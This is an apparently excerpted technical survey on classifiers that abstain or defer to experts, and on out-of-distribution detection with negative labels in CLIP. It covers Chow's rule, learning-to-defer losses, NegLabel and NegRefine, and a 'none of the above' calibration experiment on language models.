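A classifier with calibrated probabilities can abstain without an extra class. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs a fixed amount $c$. Answering with the most probable label then has an expected cost of 1 minus that label's probability, so abstaining is cheaper when

$$\max_k \eta_k(x) < 1 - c,$$

where $\eta_k(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ has label $k$. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in 1957 and 1970. If abstaining costs 0.2, the classifier should abstain whenever its top probability is below 0.8. Among cases with a top probability of 0.7, for instance, 30% of its answers would be wrong, so abstaining saves 0.1 per case. If the cost falls to 0.1, the threshold moves to 0.9 and the classifier needs no retraining.

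Deciding whether to hand a case to an expert does not require estimating the label probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) obtains Chow's rule from $K$ yes/no classifiers, each trained only to decide whether the probability of its label exceeds $1-c$. The system abstains if all of them output "no". However, the classifiers must be retrained if $c$ changes.

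Another approach is to train a separate function, called a rejector, alongside the classifier. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) compared it with Chow's rule in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*. They use "calibration" for what later papers usually call consistency, meaning that minimising the training loss with unlimited data and an unrestricted model leads to the best possible decisions. They proved that Chow's rule is consistent with probabilities trained by cross-entropy or by one-versus-all losses, which fit one yes/no classifier per label. With cross-entropy, the expected penalty for errors and rejections exceeds its minimum by at most the square root of twice the excess training loss. For example, a classifier within 0.005 of the lowest possible cross-entropy makes decisions within 0.1 of the lowest possible penalty.

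For a separate rejector, Ni and colleagues derived a condition that is hard to meet with more than two classes. The best decision depends only on the top probability. With two classes, that number determines the other one, but with three, the probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) require the same decision even though the training loss generally differs between them. For two losses built from exponentials, the ratio of two tuning constants would have to equal both

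$$(K-2) + 2\sqrt{(K-1)\tfrac{1-c}{c}} \quad\text{and}\quad 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1-c}{c}}.$$

The two required values of the ratio are equal when $K = 2$. With three classes and a cost of 0.2, they are about 6.7 and 4, so no single ratio satisfies both requirements. Ni and colleagues left open whether a different loss would work.

In an experiment with eight artificial classes and a cost of 0.4, a rejector tuned to one condition rejected nothing, and one tuned to the other rejected 28.8% of cases. Cross-entropy with Chow's threshold rejected 17.3% and came closest to the lowest possible cost. The one-versus-all classifier did worse despite its guarantee. Ni and colleagues suggest that it estimated the label probabilities poorly because its outputs don't have to sum to one.

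### A softmax with a class for deferring

If abstaining means asking an expert, the penalty for abstaining depends on how likely the expert is to be wrong. Let $r(x)$ be the chance that the expert labels $x$ correctly. The best policy is to defer when $r(x) \ge \max_k \eta_k(x)$. For example, a radiologist who labels 90% of a certain kind of scan correctly should take over when the classifier's top probability is 0.85, but not when it is 0.95. Chow's rule is the special case in which $r(x) = 1-c$ for every input.

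One way to apply this policy is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, objected that a small classifier trained this way cannot specialise in the cases that the expert finds hard. In their example, the expert labels the larger of two groups perfectly. A straight line can separate the classes within the smaller group, but no straight line can separate them in both groups. A linear classifier trained alone is likely to separate the classes in neither group, whereas joint training can fit the classifier to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

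Mozannar and Sontag therefore gave a single network $K+1$ logits, one for each label and one for deferring, and put them all through one softmax. Call the resulting probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and $d$. For a training example with true label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log d.$$

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the expert is wrong. When the expert is right, the example has two correct targets, and raising the probability of one leaves less for the other.

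To find the optimum, consider all the cases that look like $x$. Label $k$ occurs in a share $\eta_k$ of them and the expert is right in a share $r$, so the average loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \log p_k - r \log d.$$

The weights $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ and $r$ sum to $1+r$, while the outputs have to sum to 1. A sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight, which gives

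$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+r}, \qquad d = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

Dividing every weight by $1+r$ does not change their order, so deferring whenever $d$ is the largest output is the best policy. Mozannar and Sontag concluded that their loss is consistent and that it settles the question that Ni and colleagues left open.

Suppose that three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the expert is right 90% of the time. The ideal network outputs 0.316, 0.158 and 0.053 for the labels and $d = 0.474$ for deferring. It correctly defers, but 0.474 is neither the chance that the expert is right nor the chance that deferring is the better choice, which is certain here. Even if the expert were always right, $d$ would be only 0.5.

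Dividing each $p_k$ by $1-d$ still recovers the closed-set probability, as it would with a benign class. But a benign label excludes the other labels, whereas an expert can be right about a scan with any diagnosis.

The chance that the expert is right can be recovered from the formula for $d$:

$$r = \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

The classifier can make the basic decision to defer without this number, but reporting the expert's reliability or adding a consultation fee without retraining requires it.

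The formula works at the optimum, where $d$ is never above 0.5, but a softmax can output any value between 0 and 1. If a network outputs $d = 0.6$, the implied probability $r$ that the expert is right is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, which is impossible. At $d = 0.8$ it is 4, and it grows without limit as $d$ approaches 1. The formula also magnifies small errors. For an expert who is nearly always right, an error of 0.01 in $d$ becomes an error of about 0.04 in $r$.

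A consistent loss can still lead to these errors, because consistency concerns the minimum over all possible functions. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that practitioners normally optimise over a restricted class of models. It proposes a loss that, when minimised, gives an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule whenever the class contains one.

### Replacing the softmax with sigmoids

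Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that impossible estimates are common in practice. They trained Mozannar and Sontag's network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. When the expert is right 75% of the time, the correct $d$ is 0.43, so an estimate only 0.08 too high implies an $r$ above 1. The estimated $r$ was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After Verma and Nalisnick lowered those values to 1, the ECE of the estimated $r$ was 7.58%.

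Verma and Nalisnick's alternative has $K+1$ sigmoids, one for each label and one for whether the expert is right. If the expert correctly labels a picture of a cat, the target is "yes" for both "cat" and "expert right", and "no" for every other label. Raising one of these two probabilities no longer lowers the other, and the last sigmoid estimates $r$ directly. They proved that this loss is also consistent, and in the same experiment it reduced the ECE to 3.01%. The disadvantage is that the label probabilities no longer have to sum to one.

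In a second CIFAR-10 experiment, the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. The ECE was 1.68% for the sigmoid, 3.32% for $d/(1-d)$ and 37.15% for $d$. Most of the error for $d$ would remain even with perfect training, because the ideal $d$ is only 0.5 on the seven classes where the expert is always right. That alone produces an ECE of about 35%.

Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. The simulated expert was a second network that also received information such as the patient's age. The distance between the distributions of predicted and true expert error was 8.0 with sigmoids and 26.7 with the softmax. The sigmoid system's accuracy was competitive with that of the other methods on skin lesions, and higher on hate speech and on photographs of galaxies.

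The estimates in these comparisons were not recalibrated. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to recalibrate the softmax version, because its estimates can exceed 1 and its outputs depend on one another. With a single expert, it seems possible to correct the estimate of $r$ more simply, by fitting a curve from $d$ to the share of held-out cases that the expert gets right. But this would not improve a classifier that joint training had weakened.

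### Symmetric losses and the asymmetric softmax

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) argued that the unbounded estimate comes from the symmetry of the loss rather than from the softmax. A loss is symmetric if renumbering its $K+1$ outputs makes no difference, so that "defer" has the same role as any label. Mozannar and Sontag's loss in effect counts an example twice when the expert is right, once with its true label and once with "defer" as its label. Cao and colleagues proved that every symmetric, consistent loss used in this way leads to an unbounded estimate of $r$. If the estimate exceeds 1, capping it at 1 still leaves it overconfident.

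Sigmoids have the same problem if the loss counts examples twice. A cat picture that the expert labels correctly then counts once as "cat, not defer" and once as "defer, not cat". Of every $1+r$ counted examples, $r$ are positive for the defer sigmoid, so its optimum is again $r/(1+r)$. Verma and Nalisnick's loss avoids this by counting the picture once, with both "cat" and "defer" as positive targets.

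Cao and colleagues kept a softmax for the labels and changed only the deferral output. With logits $u_1, \dots, u_K$ for the labels and $u_\perp$ for deferring, their asymmetric softmax gives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{e^{u_\perp}}{e^{u_\perp} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j} - \max_j e^{u_j}}.$$

The label probabilities sum to one without the deferral output, and $\hat r$ always lies between 0 and 1. The denominator of $\hat r$ omits the top label, so $\hat r$ equals the top label's probability exactly when the deferral logit equals the top label's logit. Comparing the logits therefore gives the same decision as comparing the probabilities. The loss is the sum of ordinary cross-entropy for the labels and a binary log loss for whether the expert is right. Cao and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent and that its optimum recovers both $\eta$ and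 $r$.

In the earlier fraud example, the logits were 2, 1 and 0 for the labels and 3 for the extra class, which now means "defer". An ordinary softmax again gives the extra class 0.644, so the classifier defers, but here that probability implies an $r$ of 1.81. The asymmetric softmax also leads to deferral, but it gives the labels their closed-set probabilities and estimates $r$ as 0.844.

The table shows the ECE (in per cent) of the estimated $r$ for four losses. Cao and colleagues capped the estimates from the two symmetric losses at 1. The CIFAR-100 expert is simulated and is right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes. The experts for the other two datasets are based on real annotations.

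| Loss | CIFAR-100 | HateSpeech | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric softmax | 18.70 | 3.95 | 22.92 |
| Symmetric sigmoids | 7.47 | 1.77 | 11.68 |
| Verma and Nalisnick's sigmoids | 6.10 | 1.73 | 11.57 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 5.58 | 1.53 | 8.13 |

The asymmetric softmax has the lowest error in every column. But symmetric sigmoids do almost as well as Verma and Nalisnick's on the last two datasets, so symmetry cannot explain all the differences. The theorem shows that an estimate can exceed 1, but not how often it will.

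The systems differed much less in overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the symmetric softmax system was wrong in 24.1% of cases and the asymmetric one in 22.5%. These figures did not show how much the symmetric system relied on the expert. It deferred 40% of the images, while the asymmetric system deferred only 7%. When Cao and colleagues let each system defer at most 10%, the symmetric system's error rose to 42.3% and the asymmetric system's stayed at 22.5%.

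### Several experts

With several experts, the shared softmax has one deferral output for each. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, showed that if expert $j$ is right with probability $r_j$, the optimum and the recovered estimate are

$$d_j = \frac{r_j}{1 + \sum_i r_i}, \qquad r_j = \frac{d_j}{1 - \sum_i d_i}.$$

The estimated probability that an expert is right depends on the outputs for all the other experts. Suppose that four experts are each right 70% of the time, so that each $d_j$ should be 0.184. If the network wrongly shifts 0.05 from the labels' outputs to the first expert's, the estimate for that expert becomes 1.10. The estimates for the other three rise from 0.70 to 0.86, although their outputs are correct.

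An experiment confirmed that errors spread in this way. One simulated expert always guessed while three others improved from 20% to 95% accuracy on half of the classes. With the softmax, the guessing expert's calibration error rose almost in step with the others' accuracy, but with sigmoids it stayed low. In another test, with 4 to 20 identical experts, the average ECE was about 2% for sigmoids and 4.5% for the softmax. Yet with 20 experts the softmax system was more accurate, so better calibration didn't guarantee better decisions.

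Adding experts also weakens the training signal for the labels. With the four experts above, a label with a true probability of 0.95 has a target of only 0.25. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect on ImageNet in *When More Experts Hurt* by adding simulated experts on different groups of dog breeds. Both the classifier and the whole system became less accurate, even though more expertise was available. Earlier work on a single expert had found this kind of underfitting only when consulting the expert carried an additional penalty.

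For each example, Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. They proved that it is consistent and recovers the experts' accuracies. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, dispute that it recovers the accuracies, because the optimum depends on which expert currently has the highest score. Training lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so a small early lead can become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, on examples that other experts also got right, PiCCE never selected the specialist, while Montreuil and colleagues' method selected the specialist with probability 0.994.

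Montreuil and colleagues use a softmax for the labels and an independent sigmoid for each expert. Unlike in the asymmetric softmax, the label logits don't enter the estimates of the experts' accuracy. They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. The accuracy of the whole system was 91.9% with their loss, 88.0% with Verma and Nalisnick's sigmoids, 78.3% with the asymmetric softmax and 71.2% with the original softmax loss. The classifier alone reached 90.8%. The differences were much smaller with real human answers. With 20 answers per image, the system's accuracy was 96.2% with their loss and 95.3% to 96.0% with the other three.

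These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how well the probabilities match frequencies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) estimates experts' accuracy from delayed feedback and evaluates regret, the extra loss compared with the best decisions. It doesn't evaluate calibration error either.

The separate outputs also lose some of the specialisation that Mozannar and Sontag wanted from joint training. The experts' answers no longer affect the loss for the labels, and can influence the classifier only through internal layers that the outputs share. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, a linear classifier without such layers would again compromise between the two groups. The advantage is that each output has its own frequency to match, either how often the label is correct or how often that expert is right.

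## CLIP with added negative labels

A background class requires outlier images and training. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It is a zero-shot classifier because it takes its labels as text at the time of use, so a user can add a benign class by typing more words into the label list. Choosing these words is hard because the benign probability depends on which words the user adds and how many.

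### How CLIP turns similarities into probabilities

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. The first turns an image into a vector $h$, and the second turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector $e_k$ of the same length. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. CLIP divides each similarity by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax over the $K$ labels on the user's list:

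$$q(k) = \frac{e^{\cos(h, e_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_j)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature is necessary because the similarities lie close together. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives similarities of about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for mismatched ones, and sets $\tau$ to 0.01. At that temperature, a similarity advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two labels by 2.72, and an advantage of 0.2 multiplies them by 485 million. At a temperature of 1, an advantage of 0.2 would multiply them by only 1.22. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the labels for an image, but it can change the probabilities from nearly uniform to almost entirely on one label.

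Suppose the list is "cat", "dog" and "car", and a photo of a cat has similarities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.16 with them. "Cat" gets a probability of 0.998. A photo of a piano might have similarities of 0.16, 0.15 and 0.20. "Car" then gets 0.98, although 0.20 is a poor match. Both are closed-set probabilities, which assume that the photo shows something on the list. The 0.98 is useless because that assumption is false for the piano.

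The similarities contain some evidence that the softmax discards. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave CLIP the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tried to detect images from four other collections. Detection had an average AUROC of 74.7% using the highest softmax probability and 88.8% using the highest similarity.

CLIP encodes the image independently of the labels and encodes each label separately. Adding a label therefore leaves the other similarities unchanged, and the identity $p(k) = q(k)(1 - p_0)$ holds exactly. Here $p_0$ is the total probability of the negative labels, the words the user adds to mean "none of the listed classes".

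### Naming the outliers or negating the listed classes

If the user knows what the unwanted images will show, the obvious negative labels are the names of those classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports tests of this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with one set as the listed classes and the other as outliers. Each image was scored by the total probability of the listed names. The paper also tests negative labels that require no knowledge of the outliers, made by putting "the opposite of" before each listed name. The table shows the AUROC in per cent.

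| Listed classes | Outliers | Listed names only | With "the opposite of" labels | With outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5 | 61.4 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 71.9 | 94.7 |

The last column has the same figure twice because both tests use the same 110 names and the same images, swapping only which set counts as the outliers. When the outliers are all alike, adding a single word can be enough. For photographs of house numbers, adding "number" to the CIFAR-100 names raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

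The "opposite" labels did worse than no negative labels at all. CLIP handles negation badly. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with pictures of dogs, which were about as similar to texts stating that they did not show a dog as to texts stating that they did. "The opposite of a cat" probably acts as another label about cats and takes probability from "cat" on images of cats.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the outlier-name test with ImageNet as the listed classes. The average AUROC was 84.9% at a temperature of 1, which they attribute to the original method, and 96.9% at 0.01. Changing the temperature can change how images rank against each other, even though it keeps the order of labels within each image, because it determines how much a few close matches count against many weak ones. They treat 96.9% as an upper reference point, since a real user rarely has the names of all the outliers.

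### Generated labels and a "no" encoder

ZOC, which Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, generates negative labels separately for each image. A text generator trained on captioned everyday photographs describes the image, and ZOC uses the 35 most probable words at each position of the description. The total probability CLIP gives these words is the score for "unknown". In one illustration, ZOC rejected a photo of a boat even though "boat" was not among the generated words, because other generated words fitted the photo better than the listed classes did.

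Over five small benchmarks, ZOC had an average AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for CLIP's highest softmax probability. But the generator also describes images of listed classes, often using a synonym for the class name. For a cup of espresso, a listed class in one test, it produced "coffee", which took enough probability to make the image look unknown. This happens more often with a long list of specific classes, and on ImageNet ZOC did worse than using no negative labels.

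ZOC's probabilities are also hard to interpret because each image has its own list of generated words. Esmaeilpour and colleagues point out that these words include function words such as "the", and that keeping them doesn't affect AUROC because they occur in every description. Each one still adds a term to the softmax denominator, which changes the probabilities.

CLIPN teaches the model negation instead. Wang and colleagues kept CLIP's two encoders fixed and trained a copy of the text encoder on phrases such as "a photo without a cat". Let $e_k^{\text{no}}$ be the vector it gives for label $k$. A softmax over just the positive and the negative phrase gives the probability that label $k$ does not fit:

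$$n_k = \frac{e^{\cos(h, e_k^{\text{no}})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h, e_k)/\tau} + e^{\cos(h, e_k^{\text{no}})/\tau}}.$$

In the better of the two decision rules, each listed class $k$ gets probability $q(k)(1 - n_k)$ and an unknown class gets the remainder. If "cat" and "dog" have closed-set probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $n_k$ values of 0.2 and 0.7, then "cat" gets 0.72, "dog" gets 0.03 and "unknown" gets 0.25. This resembles the identity, except that each class has its own factor $1 - n_k$ in place of the common $1 - p_0$, so the ratio of "cat" to "dog" changes from 9 to 24.

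On ImageNet, CLIPN reached an average AUROC of 93.1%. Its unknown class doesn't depend on a list of negative words, but training fixes a base rate for $n_k$ because the main loss gives equal total weight to images paired with their own captions and images paired with other captions. At best, then, $1 - n_k$ matches observed frequencies only for labels that fit half of the images. For rarer labels, it needs the same kind of base-rate correction as a background class.

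### NegLabel and the number of negative labels

NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, needs neither a generator nor training. It starts from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps words whose text vectors are far from those of the listed classes. To measure how far a word is from the list, it sorts the word's distances to all the listed labels and takes the one at the 5th percentile, close to the smallest. This makes one odd listed label less likely to exclude a good word. The 10,000 words with the largest values become negative labels $\tilde{e}_1, \dots, \tilde{e}_M$, and the score is the total probability of the listed labels:

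$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_k)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, \tilde{e}_j)/\tau}}.$$

This score is $1 - p_0$ for a softmax over the listed and negative labels together. Because it sums over the listed classes, confusion among them doesn't lower it. For example, an image that could be a husky or a malamute still scores high if both are listed.

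The number of negative labels strongly affects the probabilities. If every negative word has a similarity of 0.20 with the cat photo discussed above, "cat" has odds of about 22,000 to 1 against any single negative word, but the small probabilities of many negative words add up.

| Negative words | "Cat" | All negative words together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | none |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.954 | 0.043 |
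| 10,000 | 0.687 | 0.312 |
| 50,000 | 0.306 | 0.694 |

With 50,000 words, the softmax implies that the image probably belongs to no listed class, even though "cat" is correct and still the best match on the list. Real similarities vary, so a few close words usually matter more than the rest. A single word with a similarity of 0.30 would halve the probability of "cat".

Doubling the number of words that are equally similar to the image doubles the odds of "unknown", so the length of the word list has the same effect as the share of outliers in the training data of a classifier with a background class. But nobody chooses the length to match how often unknown images occur.

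Jiang and colleagues chose it for detection, and they have an argument for making it large. Treat each negative word as a yes/no test that an image passes if the similarity exceeds some cutoff. Suppose an image of a listed class passes each test with probability $p_1$, and an outlier passes with a higher probability $p_2$. If the tests are independent, the average number of passes grows in proportion to $M$ but its standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$, so the two groups of images move apart. If the threshold accepts 95% of the listed-class images, the share of outliers that it also accepts is approximately

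$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_1 - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2 - p_1)}{\sigma_2}\right), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.02$, this false positive rate is 33% for 500 words and 2% for 2,000.

In practice, useful, independent words run out. Later words repeat earlier ones or lie closer to the listed classes, so they are less good at separating outliers from images of those classes. On ImageNet, the average AUROC was 91.6% with 1,000 negative words, 94.2% with 10,000 and 92.7% with 50,000. The 100 words furthest from the listed classes gave 53.2%, barely better than guessing, while 100 random words gave 90.3%. The furthest words seem to be so unusual that they match outliers no better than they match images of the listed classes.

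NegLabel's FPR95 with 10,000 words averaged 25.4%, but ranged from 1.9% for iNaturalist, a collection of plant photographs, to 43.6% for textures. MCM, an earlier method, computes a softmax over only the listed labels, at a higher temperature, and thresholds the highest probability. Its FPR95 averaged 43.9%. NegLabel's advantage was greater on sketches of the ImageNet classes, where its AUROC was 93.6% and MCM's was 82.3%. NegLabel's FPR95 rose to 36.8% with "a photo of a" before each label instead of "the nice".

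### Negative labels that are true of the image

A word can be far from most listed classes and still describe one of them. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, give the example of a daisy from ImageNet that the existing methods rejected because two kinds of daisy were among the negative labels. They report the similarities, and a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 over the four best-matching labels gives these probabilities:

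| Label | Similarity | Listed labels only | With negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy (listed) | 0.319 | 0.997 | 0.034 |
| Pinwheel (listed) | 0.262 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| African daisy (negative) | 0.342 | none | 0.342 |
| Blue-eyed African daisy (negative) | 0.348 | none | 0.623 |

Every African daisy is a daisy, so "daisy" should be at least as probable as "African daisy", but a softmax divides probability between the two. CLIP also tends to give specific labels higher similarities than general ones, so the negative label, "African daisy", gets the larger share.

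Place names cause a similar problem. For a picture of a beach, the similarity was 0.275 for the listed class "beach" and 0.315 for "Costa Rica", although the picture was not taken there. CLIP's training data may include many beach pictures with captions that mention Costa Rica.

NegRefine uses a language model to remove both kinds of word. The model checks whether each negative label is a proper noun, and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten listed classes most similar to it. The first check removed 1,749 words, about a fifth of the list, and the second removed 307. Ansari and colleagues did not rely on WordNet's hierarchy, partly because it places "African daisy" beside "daisy" instead of beneath it.

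Filtering can't help when an image shows two things. One ImageNet picture of a bee also shows a tickseed sunflower, which is a reasonable negative label. The similarities are 0.302 for "bee" and 0.319 for the flower, so a softmax over the two gives "bee" only 0.15, even though both labels are true. NegRefine therefore adds the combined text "bee and tickseed sunflower", which has a similarity of 0.344. A softmax over the combined text and the flower label alone gives the combined text 0.92. A high value suggests that "bee" adds something to the description. NegRefine repeats this for the five best listed and five best negative labels and adds twice the highest value to NegLabel's score.

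The test images also needed correction. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check of 400 images from each of the common outlier collections. In Places, a collection of scenes used in the NegLabel tests, 59.5% of the checked images showed an ImageNet class. A classifier that correctly recognises the class in such an image is marked wrong, so they compared the methods on four cleaner collections, including NINCO, whose 5,879 images people had checked one by one. CSP, in the table, is a 2024 extension of NegLabel that combines adjectives with general nouns such as "creature" and "item". All figures are percentages.

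| Method | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 75.2 | 80.2 | 91.0 | 78.7 |
| MCM | 86.0 | 52.6 | 32.2 | 79.3 |
| CLIPN | 88.6 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 66.5 |
| NegLabel | 89.3 | 35.1 | 1.9 | 68.7 |
| CSP | 90.0 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 68.7 |
| NegRefine | 91.8 | 30.1 | 1.5 | 62.0 |

Adding just the filter to CSP lowered the average FPR95 to 31.9%, and adding just the combined texts lowered it to 31.7%. Using a larger version of CLIP lowered NegRefine's average to 23.3%. On a subset with ten ImageNet classes, NegRefine did slightly worse than CSP, probably because so few classes leave little overlap to repair. Even the best method in the table accepts more than half of the NINCO images.

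*NegAS* (2026) extends negative labels to object detection, where a model must also locate the objects. A language model proposes candidate labels, and the method keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the listed labels. Taken literally, this rule could cause the daisy problem again. If the list contains "daisy" and "truck", the rule could keep "African daisy" because its similarity to "truck" is low, even though it is very similar to "daisy".

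### Good detection without calibrated probabilities

The studies of outlier naming, ZOC, CLIPN, NegLabel and NegRefine all measured detection by AUROC, and most also used FPR95. None measured calibration, and several of their design choices change the probabilities much more than the detection results.

One such choice is how to group the negative words. NegLabel divides its 10,000 words into 100 groups, computes $S$ with each group separately and averages the results, to limit the effect of accidental matches. In the cat example, this raises the total probability of the listed labels from 0.69 to 0.995, just as subtracting $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ from every negative logit would. Yet on ImageNet, grouping raised the AUROC only from 93.8% to 94.2%.

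The temperature also affects the scores. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 changed NegLabel's AUROC only from 94.2% to 93.1%. But if an image's similarity to its best listed label is 0.02 higher than its similarity to a single negative word, the same change raises the listed label's probability from 0.88 to more than 0.99999999. NegRefine's final score can reach 3, so it isn't a probability.

The published error rates allow a rough check of whether NegLabel's score is calibrated. In one illustration, Ansari and colleagues give 0.91 as the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images. About two thirds of the NINCO images also pass a threshold set this way. In a test set with equal numbers of both, about 95 ImageNet images would score above 0.91 for every 67 NINCO images, so only 59% of the images above the threshold would belong to a listed class. If the score were calibrated, at least 91% of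 them would. The score could be calibrated only if NINCO images made up no more than about 12% of the set.

If the outliers were the plants from iNaturalist instead, fewer than 2% of them would pass, and about 98% of the images above the threshold would belong to a listed class. The same range of scores therefore corresponds to a frequency of 59% or 98%, depending on the outliers. A user could fit a curve from $S$ to the observed share of listed-class images, but a curve fitted with plants would greatly overestimate that share on NINCO. Detection with negative words doesn't require collecting outlier images, but calibration still requires a sample of the images the classifier will be used on.

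### Softmax training and sigmoid training

CLIP depends on the list because of how it was trained. For a batch of $N$ images and their captions, it learns to match each image to one of the $N$ captions and each caption to one of the $N$ images, so there is always a correct option. The loss uses a softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits, so training never establishes how high the similarity must be for a text to fit an image.

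SigLIP, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, has the same pair of encoders but treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes/no question. Its probability that text $k$ belongs to the image is

$$\sigma\bigl(t \cos(h, e_k) + b\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and training sets the scale $t$ and the offset $b$. Adding 10,000 negative words would leave the probability of "cat" unchanged. "Bee" and "tickseed sunflower" could both be near 1, and so could "daisy" and "African daisy". All the labels could also be near 0 for the piano, so the classifier can reject it without any negative label.

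This independence doesn't make the probabilities calibrated for labelling. In a batch of 10,001 pairs, each image is compared with its own caption and 10,000 captions from other images. With ideal training, the sigmoid gives the frequency of true pairs among these comparisons, where the base rate is about 0.01%. Suppose a photo makes the caption "a photo of a cat" 10,000 times as likely as it is on average. The ideal output is then 0.5. But if 10% of a user's images show cats, and captions are a fair guide to what images show, the probability that this photo shows a cat is about 0.999. Adding $\ln 10{,}000 - \ln 9 \approx 7.0$ to the logit corrects for the difference in base rates.

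Captions are only a rough guide to which labels are true, however. The loss counts "a photo of a cat" as wrong for another image in the batch, even if that image also shows a cat, because the caption came from a different photo. The sigmoid therefore estimates the probability that a text is the image's own caption, which can differ from the probability that the label is true. The size of this difference can vary by label, since people are more likely to mention a cat in a caption than the carpet beneath it. One offset for all labels is therefore unlikely to be enough, and each label's scores need to be compared with how often that label is true.

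## Exam questions with "none of the above" as an option

CLIP scores each label separately, whereas a language model taking a multiple-choice exam reads the question and all the options together, then divides its probability among the options' letters. A "none of the above" option acts as a benign class. Exams are useful for studying such a class because the experimenter decides how often it is correct.

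### Replacing option D

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They used MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, each with options A to D. The largest model was well calibrated in this format.

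A model can achieve this just by comparing the options with one another. To test whether it could also tell that an option was wrong in itself, Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D of every question with "none of the above". The new option was correct only where D had been, which was about a quarter of the questions.

They compared accuracy and the calibration of option D alone on the two versions, measuring calibration with ten bins that held equal numbers of predictions. Accuracy fell sharply and the calibration of D became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave "none of the above" too little probability and chose it too rarely. The prompt contained five solved examples. Raising the number to 20 did not help, although "none of the above" would have been the right answer in about five of the 20.

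The same models did well without a list of options. Kadavath and colleagues showed them one proposed answer at a time, either the right one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether it was true or false. On BIG-Bench, another large collection of tasks, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

### Where the missing probability goes

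The probabilities of the four options sum to one, so if "none of the above" gets too little, the three listed options together get too much. Suppose "none of the above" is correct for 25% of questions but gets an average probability of 10%. The listed options then share 90%, although one of them is correct for only 75% of questions. If both totals are split evenly, each listed option gets an average probability of 30% but is correct for 25% of questions.

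The excess is largest for the option to which the model gives the highest probability. If B has a closed-set probability of 0.8 and the correct $p_0$ is 0.4, B should get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that sets $p_0$ to 0.1 gives it 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

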